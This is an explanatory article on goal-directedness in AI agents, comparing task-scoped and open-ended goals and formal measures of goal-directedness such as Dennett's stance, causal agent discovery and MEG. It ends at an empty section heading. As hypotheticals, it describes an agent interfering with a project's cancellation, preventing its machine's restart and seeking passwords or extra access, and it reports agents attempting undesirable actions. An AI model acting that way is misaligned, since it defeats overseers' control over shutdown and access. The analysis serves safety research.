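# Goal-directedness in AI systems: task-scoped and open-ended goals, and how to tell them apart

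## What it means to say that an AI agent has a goal

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around bringing about some outcome. People attribute goals to one another and to animals, and more loosely to machines. The idea matters to AI safety researchers because a system that works toward an outcome tends to find ways round obstacles, some of which people may have put there on purpose. How long a goal lasts also matters. It may end with the current task, last through a working session, or have no end, and two systems that work equally hard on the same task can differ in this respect.

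### Models, agents and sessions

A model is a trained neural network, today usually one that takes in text and produces text. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine its output. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it act repeatedly, use tools and keep notes. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, describes the loop that such software runs. The software calls the model, carries out whatever the output indicates, such as reading a file or running a command, and repeats this until the task is complete or the user cancels it.

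An instance is one running copy of a model, and many instances can share the same weights. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes 1,000 agents, all copies of one model, that together turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. On long jobs, the software may summarise older material to make room, and the agent then continues from a summary of its earlier work. A session is a continuous period of deployment with a shared record. It can include many tasks and continue across restarts. A task is a single piece of assigned work with a condition for completion. For example, a user might ask for a new feature and then, in the same session, for tests of that feature.

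A policy is the rule, possibly a random one, that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. Reward is the score a training process gives to behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is a stretch of behaviour that training rewards as a unit.

A utility function U assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) describes utility as a numerical correlate of desire, much as subjective probability is of belief. Utility is easily confused with reward, which is a signal used during training. A utility function describes what the finished agent's choices favour, and the two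 are not guaranteed to match.

### A job to finish by morning

One evening, a developer finds that a test is failing. (A test is a short program that checks whether another program does what it should.) She asks a coding agent to get the test to pass by morning. The agent reads the code, guesses at the fault, edits a file and reruns the test. When the test fails again, the agent tries something else, and it keeps trying through the night until the test passes.

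Runs of this length are now ordinary. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that in the longest sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, the time the agent worked before stopping had nearly doubled in three months, to over 45 minutes. By October, an executive at the marketing agency Monks was describing unsupervised coding runs of 36 to 48 hours (Digiday, *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*). Hu (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, left agents to build a first-person shooter game over several days and more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing. More than 1,000 agents took eight days to build the operating system prototype that Business Today describes. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the news agency Anadolu in August that the defining feature of these agents is that they keep working after the human steps away,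 even to sleep.

Now suppose that the developer could have had any of three agents working for her that night.

The *test agent*'s goal is to get this one test to pass, and that goal ends when the test passes or she calls the job off. The *session agent*'s goal is to do everything she has asked for in the current session, including the feature from that afternoon and the documentation she wants tomorrow, and it ends when the session closes. The *project agent*'s goal is the success of the software project, which has no end date and no state that would count as finished.

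All night, the three agents do the same things, and in the morning the developer finds three identical logs. A passing test is what she asked for, part of the session's work, and good for the project, so all three goals favour the same edit at each step. The agents' behaviour can differ only when their goals favour different actions, for example if the test passes early with money left in the budget, or if a message arrives at five announcing that the company will cancel the project. The message gives the project agent a reason to interfere, but gives the test agent no reason to do anything. Whether the project agent does interfere depends on what else it cares about, such as staying within its permissions. The exact definitions of these kinds of scope come later.

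Current products make the problem easy to overlook because they have a setting called a goal. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a manual page for Claude Code, gives an example much like the developer's request, in which all the tests in one folder must pass and an automatic style check must be clean. After each turn, a separate small model checks the conversation to determine whether the condition holds, and if it doesn't, the software starts another turn. Anthropic calls the setting session-scoped because it clears once the condition holds and comes back if the user resumes a session that ended with the goal unmet. Codex has a similar feature, and OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes the goal as belonging to one thread of work, not to the agent's global memory.

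These controls are useful, but they govern only the text of the instruction and the software loop that runs the model. The developer could have typed the same condition for the test agent, the session agent and the project agent, and the software would have stopped all three at the same moment. What each model's weights favour is a separate question, and there may be no fact about it. The instruction is also hard to word well. OpenAI warns that an instruction to fix one failing checkout test may be too narrow if the fault lies in an upstream dependency, while an instruction to improve the whole system is too broad to check.

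### Attributing a goal

What would make it true that the developer's agent has one of these goals and not another? The best-known philosophical answer that starts from behaviour is Daniel Dennett's. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work out the thing's physical make-up and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore its make-up and assume it will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predict that it will act to get what it wants.

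On this view, attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. Nobody can predict the overnight agent's edits by working through billions of weights. Knowing the design of the loop lets the developer predict that the software will call the model again after each step, but little more. If she supposes that the agent wants the test to pass, she can predict that it will rerun the test after an edit and look for another fix if the first one fails, though not which line it will change. Dennett makes the same point about chess, where using the stance rarely identifies a single move but narrows a long list of legal moves to a handful.

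The method may attribute goals too readily. Dennett raises this worry himself, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which would fit its behaviour. Utility functions raise the same problem, since one can always write a function that assigns 1 to exactly what a system did and 0 to everything else. Dennett answers that the supposed desire doesn't help the audience predict what the lectern will do, because they already knew it would do nothing and made up the desire to fit.

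A second worry is that goals then exist only for observers who need them. Dennett imagines Martians so good at physics that they can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement without thinking of him as wanting anything. He argues that they would still miss something real, which is that the broker could have placed the same order with indefinitely many different movements and words, and the market would have responded in the same way. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. Similarly, the overnight agent could have made the test pass with many different edits, and someone who looked only at the edits would not see that they share this result.

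The rival view holds that a goal must be a real state inside the system. Dennett compares this view to how people think of infection, where someone either carries the virus or doesn't, and an outside observer can only make a good guess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept a similar view of belief, in which a person who believes something has a stored representation of it that helps cause what they do. On a view like Dennett's, beliefs are more like the equator, which is not a line on the ground, although it is true that some countries lie on it. Both accounts extend naturally to desires and goals.

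Dennett thinks that people confuse two claims. The first is that behaviour shows the pattern that the intentional stance picks out, which he regards as beyond serious doubt for humans. The second is that a matching pattern inside the head produces the pattern in behaviour. He expects some version of the second claim to prove true of human brains, but denies that it has to be.

If a goal is an inner state, there is a definite fact about which goal each of the three agents has, even though their logs are identical, and someone who could read the weights well enough might discover it. If a goal is a pattern in behaviour, the pattern includes what the agent *would* do in other circumstances as well as what it did that night. The test agent and the project agent would respond differently to a message that the project was cancelled, so they have different goals even if no such message ever comes.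 The two views disagree only about agents that would behave alike in every possible circumstance. Someone who thinks goals are inner states can say that such agents still have different goals. Dennett accepts that rival interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, and that there is then no fact about which is right.

Language model agents fit the inner-state view in an unexpected way, since some of their inner states are readable English sentences. The philosophical paper *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such agents have beliefs and desires even by the demanding standard of Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language. That seems right about the developer's instruction, which sits in the context window and helps to cause each step. But the instruction does not identify the agent's scope, because the same sentence is in all three context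 windows. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from standing dispositions, which it would encode in its weights. What makes the project agent a project agent could be a standing disposition that nothing happened to trigger overnight.

An agent doesn't need a mind to have a goal in this sense. Chalmers points out that words like "goal" and "model" involve fewer philosophical assumptions than "desire" and "belief", and he is willing to say that even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

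The intentional stance is harder to apply to language models than to animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that it works well on animals because observers already have a fair idea of what animals want, such as food and safety, and can infer their beliefs from their actions. With a language model, observers are unsure both what it wants and what it believes. Suppose the overnight agent notices another failing test and leaves it alone. It may not care about the test, or it may care but believe that a colleague is already fixing it. The log may be consistent with either explanation.

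Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a related question in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might want this cheese or any cheese, and might want to eat it now or claim it for later. More generally, they ask how anyone could tell a goal described by the propositions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ from one that adds a further proposition *p*ₙ₊₁. The same problem applies to scope, since "the test passes" and "the test passes and the project thrives ever after" differ by one clause. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

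That conclusion looks stronger than the argument can support. One run through the maze is consistent with many goals, but an experimenter can rule some of them out by moving the cheese or withholding it until the next day. A more modest problem remains, because there is no end to the clauses that could be added to a goal, and testing can distinguish only the goals that someone thought to compare.

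### Subgoals, strength and scope

One of Dennett's rules for the intentional stance is to attribute to a system a desire for whatever it believes to be the best means to its other ends. Some means, such as resources, access or the system's own continued operation, serve a very wide range of ends. When an agent seeks them for that reason, AI safety researchers call them instrumental subgoals. If the fault lies in a file that the overnight agent cannot open, a password would help, even though the agent has no interest in passwords as such. If the machine is due to restart at two, preventing the restart would also help.

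At two in the morning, all three agents have a use for the password and for staying switched on, whatever the scope of their goals. Scope starts to matter once the test passes. The test agent then has no further use for either, while the session agent has some use for both until the session closes. The project agent always has a use for both, and also for things that wouldn't help tonight, such as spare computing power or access that might be useful next year. This is the main reason for thinking that bounded goals are safer. The test agent could still do a lot of damage in one night, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that the persistence of long-running models itself gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions.

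The strength of an agent's goal-directedness does not determine the scope of its goal. A good chess program is strongly goal-directed, but its goal covers nothing after the end of the game. A thermostat is weakly goal-directed, since all it can do is flip a switch, yet no temperature reading ever completes its goal. (It is only a partial example of an open-ended goal, because a device that never looks ahead can hardly be said to give weight to future temperatures.) A safety assessment needs to cover both strength and scope. Strength affects how likely the agent is to get past obstacles, while scope affects which outcomes it has a reason to pursue and for how long. A test of how hard the overnight agent works on its task could give the test agent and the project agent the same score, even though their goals differ in scope.

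The phrase "time horizon" can cause a similar confusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely used set of measurements called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR states that this measures difficulty, not how long an agent can run on its own; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon also doesn't measure how far into the future an agent's goal extends. A model with a time horizon of sixteen hours might finish a task of that length in a few hours and have no goal about anything that happens afterwards.

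## Goal-directedness as predictability from a goal

On Dennett's view, attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps an observer predict what the system does. Several researchers have tried to measure this, which requires deciding what counts as a goal and how to score how much it improves prediction. A utility function is not enough on its own to represent a goal, although it seems the natural choice, for a reason that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made well known.

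### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah was answering an argument that very capable AI systems will be goal-directed because their preferences will be consistent. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap she sees as an improvement. A trader can keep selling her swaps until she runs out of money. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences obey a few rules, including one against circular preferences, chooses as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. A very capable AI system would presumably not let anyone drain its resources like this. According to the argument, it will therefore maximise expected utility, and so be goal-directed.

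Shah rejects the last step. The made-to-measure function from the lectern example fits any rule for choosing actions, however silly: U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the rule picks action *a* after the history *h*, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the rule gets the maximum utility at every step. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises its own function of this kind, and no trader can exploit it, because it never trades. The theorem allows utility functions over whole histories, so "maximises expected utility" is true of every system and can't distinguish one from another.

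Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, and denies only that the theorem shows this. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence considerations do push systems toward goal-directed behaviour. Even if she is right, a measure of goal-directedness must still score the twitching robot lower than the developer's overnight coding agent, and a utility function alone cannot do that.

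### Ruling out the tailor-made goal

The twitching robot's utility function is useless because it only copies the behaviour it is meant to explain. One remedy is to penalise explanations for their length. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same record of inputs and outputs. A device description is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right when there is a wall ahead". An agent description gives a utility function and assumes that the system picks the best action for it, apart from occasional errors. In the most general version of the theory, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down starts with a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so a long goal tailored to the behaviour starts with almost no weight.

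The weighted average over all device descriptions gives M_d, the probability that a device would have produced the observed outputs. The same average over agent descriptions gives M_g. For an observer who starts out undecided between the two, Bayes' rule then gives:

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone directly, while describing the stone as wanting to reach the ground leaves the curve of its path unexplained. A goal description is more useful for the neural network that chooses moves for the Go program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal, while a mechanical description is a huge list of weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

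Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were the four balloons. Their devices reacted to the square ahead and the last move, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each path under the two kinds of description. Lower numbers mean a better fit, and a gap of 1 means one description makes the path about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

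| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Most of this matches intuition. The straight run to the balloon favours the agent description by more than 900 to one, and even the clumsy 66-step route still looks like an attempt to get somewhere. The last two rows are harder to interpret. The figure of 30.3 comes from a model in which agents may change their goal on the way. With fixed goals the figure is 92.1 and the device description wins, so the result depends on which agents the observer considers. On the random path the method gives a 92% probability of a device, but this means only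 that the device description did slightly better than the agent description. Guessing at random among the four moves each time would score about 139, which is better than either.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer, whose background knowledge sets the starting weights. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more radical. It treats the intentional stance as optional, holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents can in principle be distinguished from non-agents by whether their behaviour is optimal for some task.

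Another objection is that the method uses only the system's actual behaviour. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, imagine a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so a method of this kind may classify it as an agent. They also point out that when a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour already has the shortest possible description, so describing it in terms of a goal cannot make the description shorter.

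Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. The rock and the twitching robot don't qualify, because the rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider and the robot would go on twitching if it were wired to an alarm. A mouse on ice can qualify. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the wrong side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, going left becomes the better choice, with probability 0.7. If the mouse switches to going left after learning of the change, it was choosing its direction because of the cheese.

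Kenton and colleagues formalize this by pairing each variable in a causal model with a mechanism variable, which sets how that variable responds to the others. The mouse's rule for choosing a direction is one mechanism, and the probability of slipping is another. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others change in response. Under suitable assumptions, an algorithm can then identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

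If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so by this criterion it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes. The overnight coding agent is a less clear case. Its weights are also fixed, but it reads about its surroundings as it works. If a note in the project warns that running the test now also wipes a database, the agent may well stop running the test. To that extent, it meets the criterion even without counting its training process.

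Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, go back to observed policies and count the goals that a policy would serve. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which a system moves between states and only its current state and action affect what comes next. A reward function attaches a number to each transition. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, which is Shah's point again, but some policies are optimal for far more of them than others. So they compare two ways of producing a policy. Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks an action for each state at random. Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws a random reward function and takes a policy that is close to optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio:

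G(π₀) = P(π₀ | URS) / P(π₀ | UPS)

Nobody can enumerate all the reward functions, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio indirectly. They generate equal numbers of policies of each kind and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If the classifier assigns probability *p* to a policy having come from URS, Bayes' rule gives G = *p* / (1 − *p*), so a policy with *p* = 0.9 scores 9. A third procedure, uniform sparsity sampling (USS), attaches meaningful rewards to only a few states or transitions. A sparse reward function is simple to specify, and a policy that does well on it should have to plan several steps ahead.

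In random environments with ten states and four actions, the classifier could distinguish reward-based policies from random ones. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which reward-based policies did less. They also tended to pass through states with more exits. With the features they used, Xu and Rivera could not reliably separate sparse from ordinary rewards in these environments. They had more success in a simulated taxi game, but the classifiers there had apparently learned to recognise how often a policy stays put. When Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the scores barely changed. They call this set of results inconclusive.

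They also tried the idea on Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, Llama 2. They trained some copies on every token (a word or piece of a word) of worked solutions to maths problems, and other copies on one random token per solution. A classifier then learned to distinguish the two from their activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. When tested on copies trained with different maths problems, it rated those trained on one token per solution as the most sparsely trained, those trained on ten tokens next, and those trained on every token last. This ranking matches how much feedback the models got from each example. But all of them learned to imitate worked solutions, and the experiment doesn't show that the one-token models looked further ahead or pursued anything.

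Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can succeed, because very different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then gave the raw weights to a second classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. This test was harder than Xu and Rivera's, in which the language models all shared one starting point and the classifier read activations. Two separately trained networks can compute the same thing with their units in a different order, which makes their raw weights difficult to compare. The result is evidence against this way of reading weights, but a better one may exist.

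Xu and Rivera's definition also mixes the strength of a goal with its scope. They argue that a myopic policy, one that considers only the next reward, will score low because many other policies take the same action in a given state. They call this argument loose, and it is, because a far-sighted policy also shares its action in any one state with many others. But they deliberately favor policies that look ahead, which is partly why they use sparse rewards. A measure built this way could rank the project agent above the test agent when both work equally hard on the same test.

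### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to quantify Dennett's idea. It introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system scores highly with respect to a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its decisions well. The investigator has to specify which outcomes the goal concerns, which keeps the strength of goal-directedness separate from the scope of the goal.

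The calculation begins with a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of another mouse, which stands on firm ground and can see the cheese. S is the cheese's position, which is left or right with equal probability. D is the direction the mouse takes, and T is whether it gets the cheese. Arrows run from S to D, because the mouse reacts to what it sees, and from S and D to T. The investigator labels D as a decision and proposes a utility function on T, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

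MacDermott and colleagues then work out what behaviour this utility function predicts. For each level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They use every level because a single mistake would refute a prediction that the mouse pursues the cheese perfectly. The policies are called maximum entropy policies, since entropy is the standard measure of randomness. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse's behaviour beyond how well it succeeds. Together the policies cover every degree of competence, from always getting the cheese to always missing it.

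Call this set Π_U. The score of a policy π is:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here Pa_D is what the agent observes before decision D, |dom(D)| is the number of options the agent has at D, and E_π is an average over outcomes when the agent follows its actual policy π. The first logarithm is higher when the model π* assigns a higher probability to the choice the agent made. The second is the score for guessing uniformly at random. The formula sums the difference between the two over all decisions, using the π* that fits best.

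Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. With only one decision, the maximum entropy policies choose each direction with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β expresses how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and when β is large it almost always goes to the cheese. The model mouse goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability that this model gives to the real mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

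MacDermott and colleagues make a small labelling error in their working. They index each maximum entropy policy by its expected utility and label the best-fitting one 0.8, but 0.8 is the probability of going to the cheese. With utilities of +1 and −1, the expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Their values for β and for the score are correct.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure. One is that the score stays the same if the utility function is multiplied by any number other than zero or has a constant added to it. This is desirable because the numbers on a utility scale are arbitrary, but an older method of inferring goals from behaviour lacks this property. With the cheese utilities, that method gives an average log probability of −0.13 for the mouse that always succeeds, and doubling the utilities changes it to −0.018, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same.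 MEG avoids this because β can halve to compensate. The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such scores could be given a minus sign.

The second property is that the score lies between zero and the sum of log |dom(D)| over all decisions. A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores zero, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the only optimal one or the only worst one. The third property is that an agent scores zero for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. All policies then earn the same expected utility, and the most random policy that earns it is the uniform one, so the goal predicts the agent's decisions no better than guessing.

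The maximum score is a sum over decisions, so it grows with the length of the run. A mouse that is right 80% of the time scores 4 × 0.19 = 0.77 over four separate trials, more than the perfect mouse scores in one trial. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a longer run does supply more evidence. But comparing the raw scores of a ten-minute coding task and a night's work can't show which agent was more goal-directed. Dividing each score by its maximum gives the two mice 0.28 and 1, however many trials they run. But a step at which every option serves the goal equally well raises the maximum and can add nothing to the score, so a run with many such steps gets a low normalized score even if the agent pursued the goal throughout. The maximum also depends on whether the investigator counts each keystroke or each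 command as a decision.

The utility function is often unknown. The investigator can then choose some target variables, and MEG is the highest score that any utility function over them achieves. For the cheese variable, there are effectively three utility functions to try: one that favours getting the cheese, one that favours missing it, and one that is indifferent. The choice of targets also addresses Shah's objection. If the targets include the agent's own actions, a utility function can again be tailored to the agent's behaviour, and every policy without randomness gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model with its own text as the target. Leaving out too much also causes errors. If an agent follows instructions, the targets have to include the instruction, or an agent that does exactly what each user asks will appear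 to have no particular goal.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent walks toward a goal along the edge of a cliff while wind pushes it toward the drop. An agent that moved randomly 10% of the time scored 2.4 with respect to the environment's own reward, and one that did so half the time scored 0.20. When they used a computer search to find the best-fitting utility function, the same two agents scored 26.1 and 2.9. The large gap between the two sets of scores probably arises because the measure assumes a maximum entropy policy, which makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these agents were just as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else.

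The second CliffWorld experiment bears more directly on which goal an agent has. The investigators enlarged the goal from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. The score with respect to the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since an easier target makes success weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36. With four goal squares available, the optimal agent always headed for the nearest ones, so a narrower goal that counted only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it was really optimising. (With a single goal square, the search found a best fit of only 34.3, below the 37.8 of the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search may miss the best function, so its result is a lower bound.)

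Another theorem compares an agent's scores for near and distant goals. If an agent's decisions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score with respect to tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score with respect to next week's. The proof assigns each possible state of tomorrow a value equal to the average utility next week would bring if that state came about. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both goals, so any prediction that follows from the goal about next week also follows from a goal about tomorrow. An investigator therefore doesn't have to wait a year to find signs of the project agent's goal. The agent should already be steering toward particular states tomorrow, perhaps ones in which it has more access than it needs, and the score will reflect this if access is among the target variables. A high score for tomorrow doesn't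 imply a high score for next week, since an agent may care only about tomorrow.

### Goals out of reach, finer goals and other agents

Rajcic and Søgaard aim most of their objections at MEG. Several concern goals that an agent cannot influence. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so even wandering at random is optimal. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it counts any agent as goal-directed toward anything outside its control. The same problem arises for a stone whose goal is to get cheese, because it cannot move and so does as well as it can.

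MEG's formula doesn't support this reading, though the informal definition may. The mouse and the stone both score zero, by the third of MEG's proved properties. Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede this but reply that zero is also the highest possible score in the empty maze, so all behaviours there are technically equally goal-directed. That is true but not much of a problem for MEG, because a score of zero means that the goal predicts a system's behaviour no better than guessing would, and this holds for all behaviours in the empty maze.

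In Rajcic and Søgaard's better example, the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it turns. Its choice still determines its path, so the theorem as stated may not apply. But the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility, so the score is zero if the utility function covers only whether the mouse ends up in the hole. If the investigator also records the path, some utility function over paths will predict the mouse's behaviour, and the score can rise. They are right that the answer here depends on how someone chose to describe the situation.

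These examples point to a limit of MEG, which cannot measure how much an agent wants something it is unable to get. A mouse may want cheese badly in a maze that has none. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the goal is absent. Separating what an agent wants from what it is able to do takes a different measure, based on the agent's capabilities.

The objection about granularity is more fundamental, and concerns telling a goal apart from the same goal with one more clause added. Rajcic and Søgaard extend it to neighbouring goals, asking whether a mouse that wants cheese would accept cream cheese, or be satisfied by owning the legal rights to the cheese. MEG can separate such goals only where they predict different behaviour in the environment under study. If an extra clause merely adds a constant to the utility or rescales it, the two goals have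 identical scores, by the first of the proved properties. The CliffWorld result is more worrying, because there the goals did differ and MEG scored the wrong one higher. Someone who knew only how the agent behaved would have concluded that it cared about the nearest squares, but if they had then blocked those squares, it would have walked to the others.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations it samples. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate a true goal from one that happens to fit the behaviour, but they leave this to future work. The two approaches could complement each other. Kenton and colleagues' method gives only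 a yes or no, and MacDermott and colleagues show that its answer for the same mouse depends on whether the modeller has labelled some variables as mechanisms. MEG needs no such labels and measures the degree of goal-directedness, but it doesn't test what the agent would do if the world worked differently.

None of MEG's theorems covers several agents at once. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each of which can observe the other's decision while making its own. The arrows in the causal model then form a loop, so the standard calculations no longer apply. If the mice are competing, one of them also has to work out whether the other is moving away from the cheese as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Part of the problem comes from treating the decisions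 as simultaneous. Real mice react to what the other has just done, and a model with a separate variable for each moment contains no loop. An investigator could then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment if its behavior is settled, but not if each mouse is adapting to the other. Teams of coding agents that read and respond to one another's work may well be adapting to each other in this way.

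The score is difficult to compute even for one agent. MacDermott and colleagues' method requires running other policies in the same environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. They expect that the calculation may be intractable for large problems. Their experiments ran on a laptop, in a grid of 40 squares.

Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that no objective measure exists rests partly on Dennett, who allows that rival interpretations may fit a system equally well. They argue that people who take his view have already given up on measuring goals. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, without trying to identify the agents' goals. But MacDermott and colleagues claim less than this criticism supposes, since they present a score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. Two investigators who agree on the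 causal model, the target variables, the utility functions and the environment will compute the same score, but they can't learn from the calculation whether they chose the right variables. If the developer scores her overnight agent only on whether the test passes by morning, the score will not reflect any interest the agent has in what happens to the project afterwards.

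## Goal-directedness as willingness to use one's abilities

Suppose the developer comes back in the morning and the test is still failing. The agent may have lacked the skill to find the fault, or it may have had the skill but stopped after two attempts. A measure that compares what an agent did with the best possible result gives the same low score in both cases, and MEG can't distinguish them either.

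This confusion can make a dangerous agent look safe. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks where a sensible agent would hold back. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, set out to take the undesirable action in 84.4% and 88.8% of cases, above the average of 80.8% for all the models tested. They completed it in only 21.1% and 17.7% of cases because they lacked the skill.

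Tom Everitt, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to take ability out of the measure. On their definition, an agent is goal-directed to the extent that it uses the abilities it has toward the goal in its instructions. Let R be the return, meaning the score that the task awards. Then:

Goal-directedness = (E[R_actual] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_attainable] − E[R_random])

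Here E is the average over many runs. The actual return is what the agent gets, the random return is what it would get by choosing at random, and the attainable return is what it would get by making full use of its own abilities. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, the agent could manage 18 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67. The score would be the same even if a better agent could reach 20 cm. An agent that could manage only 17 cm would score 1 for the same tower.

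The ratio is sensitive to small estimation errors when an agent is barely better than chance. If the attainable return is 15.5 cm and the actual return is 15.25 cm, the score is 0.5, but underestimating the attainable return by 0.25 cm would raise it to 1.

Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, define goal-directedness to include both the intention to fulfil a goal and competence at fulfilling it, and consider competence more relevant to the dangers they study. In their business simulation, GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run, mostly by overspending its budget, while GPT-4o averaged fewer than one. On their approach, those errors make GPT-3.5 Turbo less goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues would first ask whether the model could have kept to the budget. A company deciding whether an agent is dangerous today may prefer the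 combined score, but that score can't show whether the agent has skills it isn't using.

### Estimating what a model could have done

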